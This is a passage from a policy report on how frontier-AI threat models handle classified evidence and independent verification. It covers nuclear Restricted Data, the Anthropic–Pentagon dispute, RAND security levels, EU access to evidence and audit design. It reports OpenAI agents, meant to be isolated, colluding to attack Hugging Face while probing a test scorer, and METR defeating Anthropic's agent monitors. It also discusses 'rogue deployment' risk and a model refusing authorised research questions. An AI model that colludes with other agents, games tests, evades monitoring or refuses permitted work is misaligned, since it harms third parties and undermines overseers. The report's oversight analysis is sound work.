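A foreign fund that bought a small stake without a board seat would probably cause little trouble. But officials also look at debts and foreign income, so a developer that got much of its revenue from one overseas government might have to find other customers. Under the formal agreements, the company may have to separate its computer networks from the investor's and give foreign employees and visitors distinctive badges, escorts or separate work areas. Those restrictions could be more disruptive than the investor in an AI laboratory where staff freely share code and discuss results.

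### Nuclear weapons data

Secrets about the design of nuclear weapons come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which calls them Restricted Data. They don't become public automatically after a set number of years, and only people authorised by the Energy Department can declassify them. Only that department, the Defense Department, the NRC and NASA can grant access to the data they control. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it can't on its own authority let a developer read Restricted Data.

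Access rules get stricter as the information gets more detailed. The Defense Department has a separate category for information on how the parts of a nuclear bomb work, and a contractor may share it with only "the absolute minimum number of employees" the contract requires. Those employees must first get a special briefing, and the company needs written approval to pass the information to a subcontractor.

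The Act also differs from the ordinary classification rules in a way that matters for AI, because officials have long read it as covering even weapon designs that a private person works out without government help. In 1979, the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on this reading.

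If this reading is correct, an AI model could produce Restricted Data from public textbooks, and the engineer checking its answers might not be allowed to read them. That is a good reason for Anthropic to leave tests of its models' nuclear knowledge to the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Sensitive information that isn't secret

Agencies also hold "controlled unclassified information", which they can restrict without requiring a clearance, as the NRC does with safeguards information. A summary of criminal groups' methods or a list of common weaknesses in AI companies' networks might fall into this category. Agencies can still exclude foreign nationals from some of it.

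The category covers information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds. It doesn't cover a developer's own logs just because they are sensitive. But if the developer analysed those logs for CAISI under an agreement, the analysis could become controlled information, and the developer might need permission to publish it. The developer and CAISI should settle this before the work starts, or the developer may be unable to quote its own evidence in its safety framework.

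### When a developer is in a dispute with the government

A developer's access also depends on staying on reasonable terms with at least one sponsor. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

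In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under the first law was "illegal and baseless" and retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but thought the second law didn't require one.

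The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Anthropic's products and stop contractors from using them in its work. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using them (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

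A supply-chain designation restricts what the government and its contractors buy. It is not a finding that the company's employees can't keep secrets, and neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have said publicly whether the company's clearance has changed. A designation could still lead to the loss of a clearance, because officials can end one when a company no longer needs classified information, and losing its contracts may remove that need. The company would then have to return its classified documents or dispose of them as instructed, though another agency, such as the Energy Department, could still sponsor it. A developer that wants steady access to threat data should avoid relying on one department, particularly one that is also a demanding customer.

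The two rulings also show why a company may need to see an assessment of itself. The California judge found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology worked, which the company could easily have corrected if officials had given it the chance. The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might alter its model to refuse authorised military work. There was some evidence for this. The model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says Anthropic later resolved such problems. A safeguard against misuse can look like unreliability to a customer with a legitimate use, and the two sides are more likely to resolve this if both can read the assessment.

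### What developers can safely keep

Legal permission to hold threat data has limited value if somebody can steal the data. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of the five security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

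RAND's five security levels, published in 2024 to protect model weights, describe the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is enough to stop amateurs. Level 2 covers professional hackers who make only a moderate effort against any one target, and level 3 covers organised criminal groups and disloyal insiders. A developer needs level 4 to stop most routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 to have a plausible chance against their top-priority operations.

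So if the report is right, a leading foreign intelligence service could probably get into either company with an ordinary effort. Besides allowing for a stolen copy in their threat models for misuse, both companies should then be careful about which threat data they put on their ordinary systems:

| Threat data | Who would most want it | Where a level 3 developer could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used in a recent attack | The attackers | Ordinary systems, since it soon goes out of date |
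| A general summary of criminal methods | Criminal groups | Ordinary systems, with limited access |
| Signs that a user is designing a weapon | Foreign weapons programmes | A separate network for a few employees |
| An unrepaired flaw in a pump controller | Criminals and states | A separate network, until the maker repairs it |
| A Secret assessment of a foreign state's hackers | That state | Only a facility approved for classified information |

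The Financial Times' description covers whole companies, but a small isolated network inside a company can be much safer than the rest of it. Isolating the data doesn't fully protect it, however, because a filter that looks for signs of weapons work has to run where customers use the model. A thief who copied the filter could learn something about those signs even if the original list stayed on the isolated network.

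A developer's own threat model may need the same protection as classified intelligence. If it describes how a spy could steal the model's weights and which weaknesses remain, it would save the spy months of work. But classification rules may not protect it, because it may contain no government information.

### Sharing between companies

Developers can learn a lot from each other without access to classified intelligence. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Such sharing could help with attacks like the one on the Monterrey water utility, where the intruder used two companies' models.

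Classified threat data is harder for developers to share with each other than unclassified data. Suppose an agency briefs employees at two developers about the same criminal group. Their clearances alone don't entitle them to compare notes. Each must also need the information the other has, and the agency may have deliberately told them different things.

Antitrust law also limits cooperation between developers, because it stops competitors from agreeing not to compete. Two developers that exchange a list of malicious files are unlikely to have a problem. But if they also agree to delay their next models until both have better safeguards, a regulator could treat that as an agreement to restrict supply, even if the reason is sensible. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing the evidence but deciding separately what to release.

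The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing cyber threat information when they follow its rules, and it generally exempts the exchange of this information from antitrust law. Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, explains that the Act covers sharing between private companies as well as with the government. But these protections are for information about attacks on computer systems and defences against them, so a warning that several customers had asked how to grow the same pathogen would probably not be covered.

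The Act may also expire soon. Congress set it to end in September 2025 but has extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to keep that provision.

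A long-term renewal of the Act has been stuck in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader said that negotiators were still discussing a package that might include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). If the Act lapsed, most sharing would still be legal, but companies would lose its protection and their lawyers would probably want to examine each exchange more carefully, which could cause harmful delays during an attack.

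### When Europe asks for the evidence

Suppose an American developer sells its AI model in the European Union. The developer's threat model for attacks on water utilities relies partly on a Secret NSA briefing about how many criminal groups lack knowledge of industrial equipment. The European Commission, which can demand documents from developers under the AI Act, asks to see the basis for that number.

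The developer can't show the briefing to a Commission official, even one with a European clearance. Under a principle called originator control, the government that produced a secret decides who else may see it. American rules require a designated official to approve any release to a foreign government, and a demand under European law doesn't replace that approval. If the threat model concerned nuclear weapons design, the United States could share the data only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

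The developer can ask the NSA to brief the Commission directly. A 2007 agreement between the United States and the EU on protecting each other's classified information makes this possible, but the NSA can refuse. If it agrees, the Commission can't pass the information on without American consent.

The Commission could instead ask European governments what they know. The EU has no spy agency of its own, and its intelligence analysis centre depends on what member states choose to contribute. The EU's treaties leave national security to each state and let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

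If a member state had received the same information from the NSA, originator control would stop it from sharing that information too. The United States protects its allies' secrets in a similar way. Even a foreign employee with a Limited Access Authorization can't see secrets that another government has given to the United States.

If officials from three countries confirmed the number in general terms, the Commission would still need to ask whether they had reached it independently. All three might be repeating one American report, in which case their confirmation would add no evidence.

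The developer can lawfully show the Commission its public sources, test results and misuse records, and its reasoning from them. It can also show whether its safeguards depend on the secret. In the earlier water-utility example, each newly capable group added $1 million to the expected yearly loss. A safeguard that prevents this loss and costs $600,000 a year is worth having even if there is only one such group, so the developer can defend it without mentioning the briefing.

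A safeguard that costs $5 million is worthwhile only if there are at least five groups. If the NSA tells the developer that there are ten and the developer adopts the safeguard, the Commission has little reason to object, because the classified information has led to more protection. But if public evidence points to ten groups and the developer leaves the safeguard out because the NSA says there is only one, the Commission has to accept a weaker defence based on evidence it can't examine.

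It should be much stricter in that case, and expect the developer either to justify the omission with evidence it can show or to get the NSA to confirm the point directly. If the NSA was right but refused to confirm it, the developer would spend $5 million a year to prevent $1 million of expected losses. That would waste money, but accepting the unconfirmed claim would let any developer excuse a missing safeguard by citing a briefing that nobody in Brussels could read.

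## How an independent body checks a threat model

An independent verifier is a regulator, auditor or evaluator that checks a threat model it did not write. The European Commission acts as one if it asks a developer why its threat model assumes one criminal group instead of ten. Other verifiers are private companies or non-profits, and many of them work only when a developer invites them in.

### Four checks

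A verifier can check whether a threat model is complete, plausible and current, and whether the developer has used it to choose tests and safeguards.

Nobody can prove that a threat model includes every important attacker, route and harm, because that would require a complete list to check it against. But a verifier can find gaps by comparing the threat model with one that somebody else wrote separately, or by looking for past incidents that it wouldn't have predicted. The verifier should also check which of the company's AI systems it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer has many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. A threat model could describe the main public product accurately and miss a more dangerous model that only employees use.

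A threat model is plausible if evidence supports each claim and the steps fit together. A verifier can repeat the developer's tests to see how much the AI system helps an attacker, but it needs public evidence or intelligence to check claims about the attacker. The verifier should also look for unstated assumptions. For example, a threat model that just multiplies a gang's number of attacks by 1.25 assumes that the gang is short of time. Readers could dispute that assumption if it were stated, but they could easily miss it in the calculation.

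Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping findings current by reviewing each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might examine how the company makes decisions once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to watch settings that change daily. The auditor would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when one of them changed. A threat model can also go out of date when the company hasn't changed, for example if a criminal gang hires an engineer it previously lacked.

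A verifier can check whether the developer has used the threat model by tracing each attacker in it to a test and each test result to a decision about safeguards. If the threat model is mainly about novices but all the volunteers in the tests were trained biologists, the developer hasn't used it properly.

A compliance audit is narrower, since it checks only whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises to test every new model on 200 questions about malware, and the developer does so. The developer passes the audit even if the criminals already knew how to write malware and instead needed help with pumps. Compliance audits are still worth having, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises.

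### What laws and agreements require

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The law calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026). That is narrower than a review of the threat model, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) seems to imply when it describes the audits as covering "catastrophic risk assessments". One requirement is that the developer's framework describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could presumably confirm that the description exists without judging whether the assessments are any good.

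California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate verifiers rather than developers. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply for a state designation by showing its expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The European Union's Code of Practice tells signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators can check a developer's claims about what its model can do. But they could test the model thoroughly without checking whether the developer had the right attacker in mind. The Commission, whose powers over these developers took effect in August 2026, can demand the documents behind a threat model. With enough expert staff, it could in principle make all four checks itself.

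The voluntary White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the signatories' external auditors and board committees. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluators.

| Measure | What it requires | Check it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an auditor every year from 2028 | Used, but only as far as compliance goes |
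| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; verifiers can seek a state designation | None |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register by 2029 | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent outsiders evaluate models | Plausible, for what the AI adds |
| The Commission's powers | Developers supply documents on demand | Any of the four, if the Commission chooses |
| White House Accord | Signatories hire an external auditor | Used, probably as part of a compliance audit |

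The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by having licensed verifiers assess every six months whether the largest developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. Verifiers would find that hard to judge without deciding what the risks are, so they would probably have to consider whether the threat model was complete and plausible. The bill had only been introduced when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation in October.

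Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to decide which risks need regulation, and verifiers to test a particular AI system against set requirements. This would stop a few evaluators from imposing their own priorities. But a verifier who follows the requirements too closely may say nothing about an attacker the developer has overlooked. Kalkar and colleagues do want each report to list what the verifier did not examine. Legislators could also require verifiers to report any serious danger that seems to be missing from the threat model, and still decide what to do about it.

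### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much to rely on an audit. The auditor mostly trusts what the company says at the lower levels, but assumes at the highest that the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
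| 1 | A few weeks or months; tests through an external connection, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months; internal records and interviews with staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas it didn't sample; undisclosed models | $1 million or more |
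| 3 | Several years; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

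Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal. But they also admit that level 1 wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

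An auditor at level 1 could read the threat model and notice contradictions. At level 2, it could check whether the developer had used the threat model, by repeating some of the developer's tests and finding out whether staff followed the rules before a release. At level 3, it could keep checking as the developer's systems changed.

However, the levels measure how well an auditor knows the company, not how well it knows the attackers. An auditor could read every relevant email at a developer and still not know what had held a particular gang back. Brundage and colleagues mention security clearances only at level 4, where they expect governments to be involved. Yet an auditor with three weeks and a limited budget also has to judge whether the threat model's attacker is realistic. The levels work much better for harmful behaviour by the model itself, because most of the evidence for that is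 inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, while Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. The better approach depends on the threat. A thief will look for the weakest place anywhere in the company, so an audit of theft risk should cover all of it. To assess the risk of an attack on a water utility, the auditor needs to know what customers can do with a particular product, and a finding about last year's version may be worthless.

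### Two assessments from inside the developers

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. It did another with Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One | Three |
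| Time | Three weeks | Six days, over three visits |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents | What OpenAI's agents did during the attack, and their reasons |
| Main access | The monitoring systems, which the evaluator tried to defeat | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged |
| Not covered | Other safeguards and, apparently, how staff responded to alerts | Earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs |

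At Anthropic, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of the company's systems. This is good evidence for giving evaluators internal access. The assessment tested a safeguard rather than a threat model, but a threat model that relies on monitoring to stop a misbehaving agent underestimates the danger if the monitoring has holes.

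The OpenAI assessment revealed more about the threat itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Together they did things none could have done alone, so a threat model that considered only one agent at a time would have been incomplete. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding is useful for the "aim" part of a threat model because it suggests that a badly designed test can lead to an attack on an unrelated company.

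OpenAI set the dates the evaluators could investigate. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated on the first page that it had noted in the report every removal important to its conclusions.

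METR also admitted that it knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and the admission makes them easier to trust. But any verifier that needs a company's invitation has the same reason to word its reports tactfully.

Other work by METR comes closer to checking a threat model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and judged that the agents plausibly had all three. A verifier could compare this separate threat model with a developer's own. In May, METR also published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the risks from automated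 research. A reviewer who sees only one section can test its reasoning but can't tell whether the whole report leaves out a danger.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would get the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer would need a specific reason to refuse any further request. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious problems that the developer failed to fix would go to its board and, if that didn't work, to a government body.

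Charnock et al. recognise that evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may become less independent. They suggest that colleagues from outside the company review the evaluators' findings. This should help if the reviewers can see the underlying evidence, but a developer may be reluctant to show it to more people.

### Who pays and appoints the verifier

Developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation, and often pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues recall that banks had a similar arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

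The November 2026 proposal by Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. By law, companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay it from the fund. Another body would decide which organisations were qualified to bid, and each bidder would submit a plan setting out the question, its methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would check the bidders' expertise and security before comparing prices. The developer could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not choose a more sympathetic one.

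Verifiers would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A bonus for each failure they reported would reward them for exaggerating, which would be almost as bad as a bonus for a clean report. They also could not sell the developer help with the problems they found.

A mandatory fund would also have eased METR's worry about discouraging companies, because a developer that disliked a report would still have to accept the next verifier. However, many of the proposed bodies don't exist yet, and the administrator would have few qualified evaluators to choose from. Changing verifiers often would also waste the knowledge that makes an embedded assessment useful. Appointments of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

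The proposal addresses financial ties better than shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often have the same friends and similar ideas about the risks of AI. If both groups worry mainly about biological weapons, a reviewer may not notice that the threat model barely covers fraud. It may therefore be worth hiring someone who has never worked in AI safety, such as a water utility engineer, to help check that the threat model is complete.

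A verifier also depends on whoever supplies its computing and access to models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They found that evaluators who could design an evaluation but did not control the resources it needed were at most partly independent. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

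The study has a small sample and concerns public research more than commercial audits, but it identifies a weakness in many such audits. METR, for example, designed its own analysis at OpenAI but relied on the company for data and computing. A common fund could pay for computing, but the law would have to guarantee access to the models. If the evidence is classified, a verifier also needs a clearance, which the government can refuse or withdraw.

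### When the evidence is classified

A threat model contains many conclusions, which depend on secret evidence to different degrees. An auditor who can't read that evidence can verify only some of them.

If a developer takes the number of criminal groups from an NSA briefing, an auditor without a security clearance can't check that number. It can still check the developer's arithmetic, confirm that the model's tests covered industrial equipment, and work out whether a different number would change the decision.

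An auditor can do this only if it can read the rest of the threat model. The developer should therefore put anything that paraphrases a classified report in a separate annex. If the agency agrees, the developer could mark the places in the public part that rely on the annex, so that the auditor at least knows where it can't see the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A company that refuses because secrecy law requires it to has a good reason, so the auditor shouldn't treat it as dishonest, but shouldn't accept its claim on trust either. Kalkar and colleagues propose allowing a verifier to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. This fits the case well because the company wouldn't fail, but it couldn't advertise that it had passed.

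Secrecy interferes most with checking whether a threat model is complete. If an agency has told a developer about an attacker and the developer has left that attacker out of the threat model, an auditor without a clearance won't know that anything is missing. Somebody who can read both the intelligence and the threat model has to compare them. That could be a panel of outsiders with clearances, a verifier that writes one secret and one public report, or people working for the legislature.

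A cleared panel can question the intelligence as well as the developer. For example, a biologist might tell the agency that a step it considers difficult has become routine. But clearances are slow to obtain and closed to foreign experts, so the agency may prefer panellists who already have clearance, including its own former staff. It would be better for a body outside the agency to choose the panellists, and for the government to give them fixed terms so that it can't easily remove a critic.

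Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared dependencies" to verify a company at level 4. This is hard to do with intelligence, because several panels may have to rely on the same report.

A panel or auditor can share some of what it has learned by writing two reports, a secret one with all the evidence and a public one with the conclusions and as much explanation as possible. The agency would have to check the public report for secrets. METR's statement about OpenAI's redactions could serve as an example, because it told readers whether the missing information mattered without revealing it. The panel or auditor should write a similar statement itself and be free to say that it disagreed with a deletion. Otherwise the agency could remove doubts and make the conclusion sound more certain than it does in the secret report.

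One advantage of legislative oversight is that the executive doesn't appoint the people doing it. GAO's 2006 review of the design basis threat for nuclear plants also showed that auditors can explain what was wrong with a secret decision without revealing its details.

But GAO published its review three years after the decision, and an AI developer might have replaced its models several times by then. The June 2026 order on frontier models also leaves GAO out. Legislators can act faster than GAO, but they may misunderstand technical briefings, as Senator Mark Warner may have done with Mythos.

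A sensible arrangement would therefore have a standing panel check the threat models, require it to release a public version of each report, and have GAO review the panel's work every year or two. The panel could respond quickly to a new model, and GAO could look for patterns that a single report wouldn't show, such as the panel repeatedly downgrading threats after developers complained about the cost.

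### The water-utility example with and without a clearance

In the earlier example, the AI system added $200,000 a year to the expected loss if the gang had been short of time. It added $10 million a year if the gang had lacked knowledge of the equipment and ten other groups had stayed away for the same reason. Suppose the developer assumes the gang was short of time, but an agency secretly knows that the gang and the ten other groups lacked the knowledge. The table shows what could be found out by a verifier with a security clearance and access to the agency's reports, and by one with neither.

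| Check | Without a clearance | With a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Notices that the developer considered only a gang that was already attacking, and asks who else might start | Finds the ten groups, but not any that the agency has missed |
| Plausible | Confirms that the model saves time and explains pump controls; can't tell which the gang needed | Learns that the gang needed the explanation, and can ask how good the source is |
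| Current | Checks that the tests used the latest model; can't tell whether the gang has changed | Can also check the date of the intelligence and ask for an update |
| Used | Finds tests of malware but none of pump controls | Finds the same, and knows which tests matter most |

Even without a clearance, a verifier can calculate the loss under each of the two assumptions and report how much depends on which is right. It may also be able to say what the developer should do.

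Suppose a safeguard would prevent the whole added loss and cost $2 million a year. If q is the probability that the attackers lacked knowledge rather than time, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 10q + 0.2(1 − q), which equals 2 when q is about 0.18. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if q is at least that high.

The verifier doesn't need an intelligence report to argue that the chance is that high, because the public account of the Monterrey attack describes an intruder who seemed to lack that knowledge. One case can't establish a probability, but the developer would need a good reason to put the chance below 18%. In this example, the verifier could reach the right decision without reading the secret.

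A safeguard costing $8 million is worth buying only if the probability is at least 80%. Public evidence is unlikely to settle whether it is that high, and a mistake in either direction would be expensive. The verifier with a clearance could settle it, provided the agency's source was right.

The cleared verifier would then have to explain the result to people who couldn't see the evidence. If the agency allowed the verifier to publish only that the developer had "underestimated the number of capable attackers", engineers might respond by blocking more malware. The verifier would also need to tell them in the public report to test pump controls, as the verifier without a clearance had already recommended.
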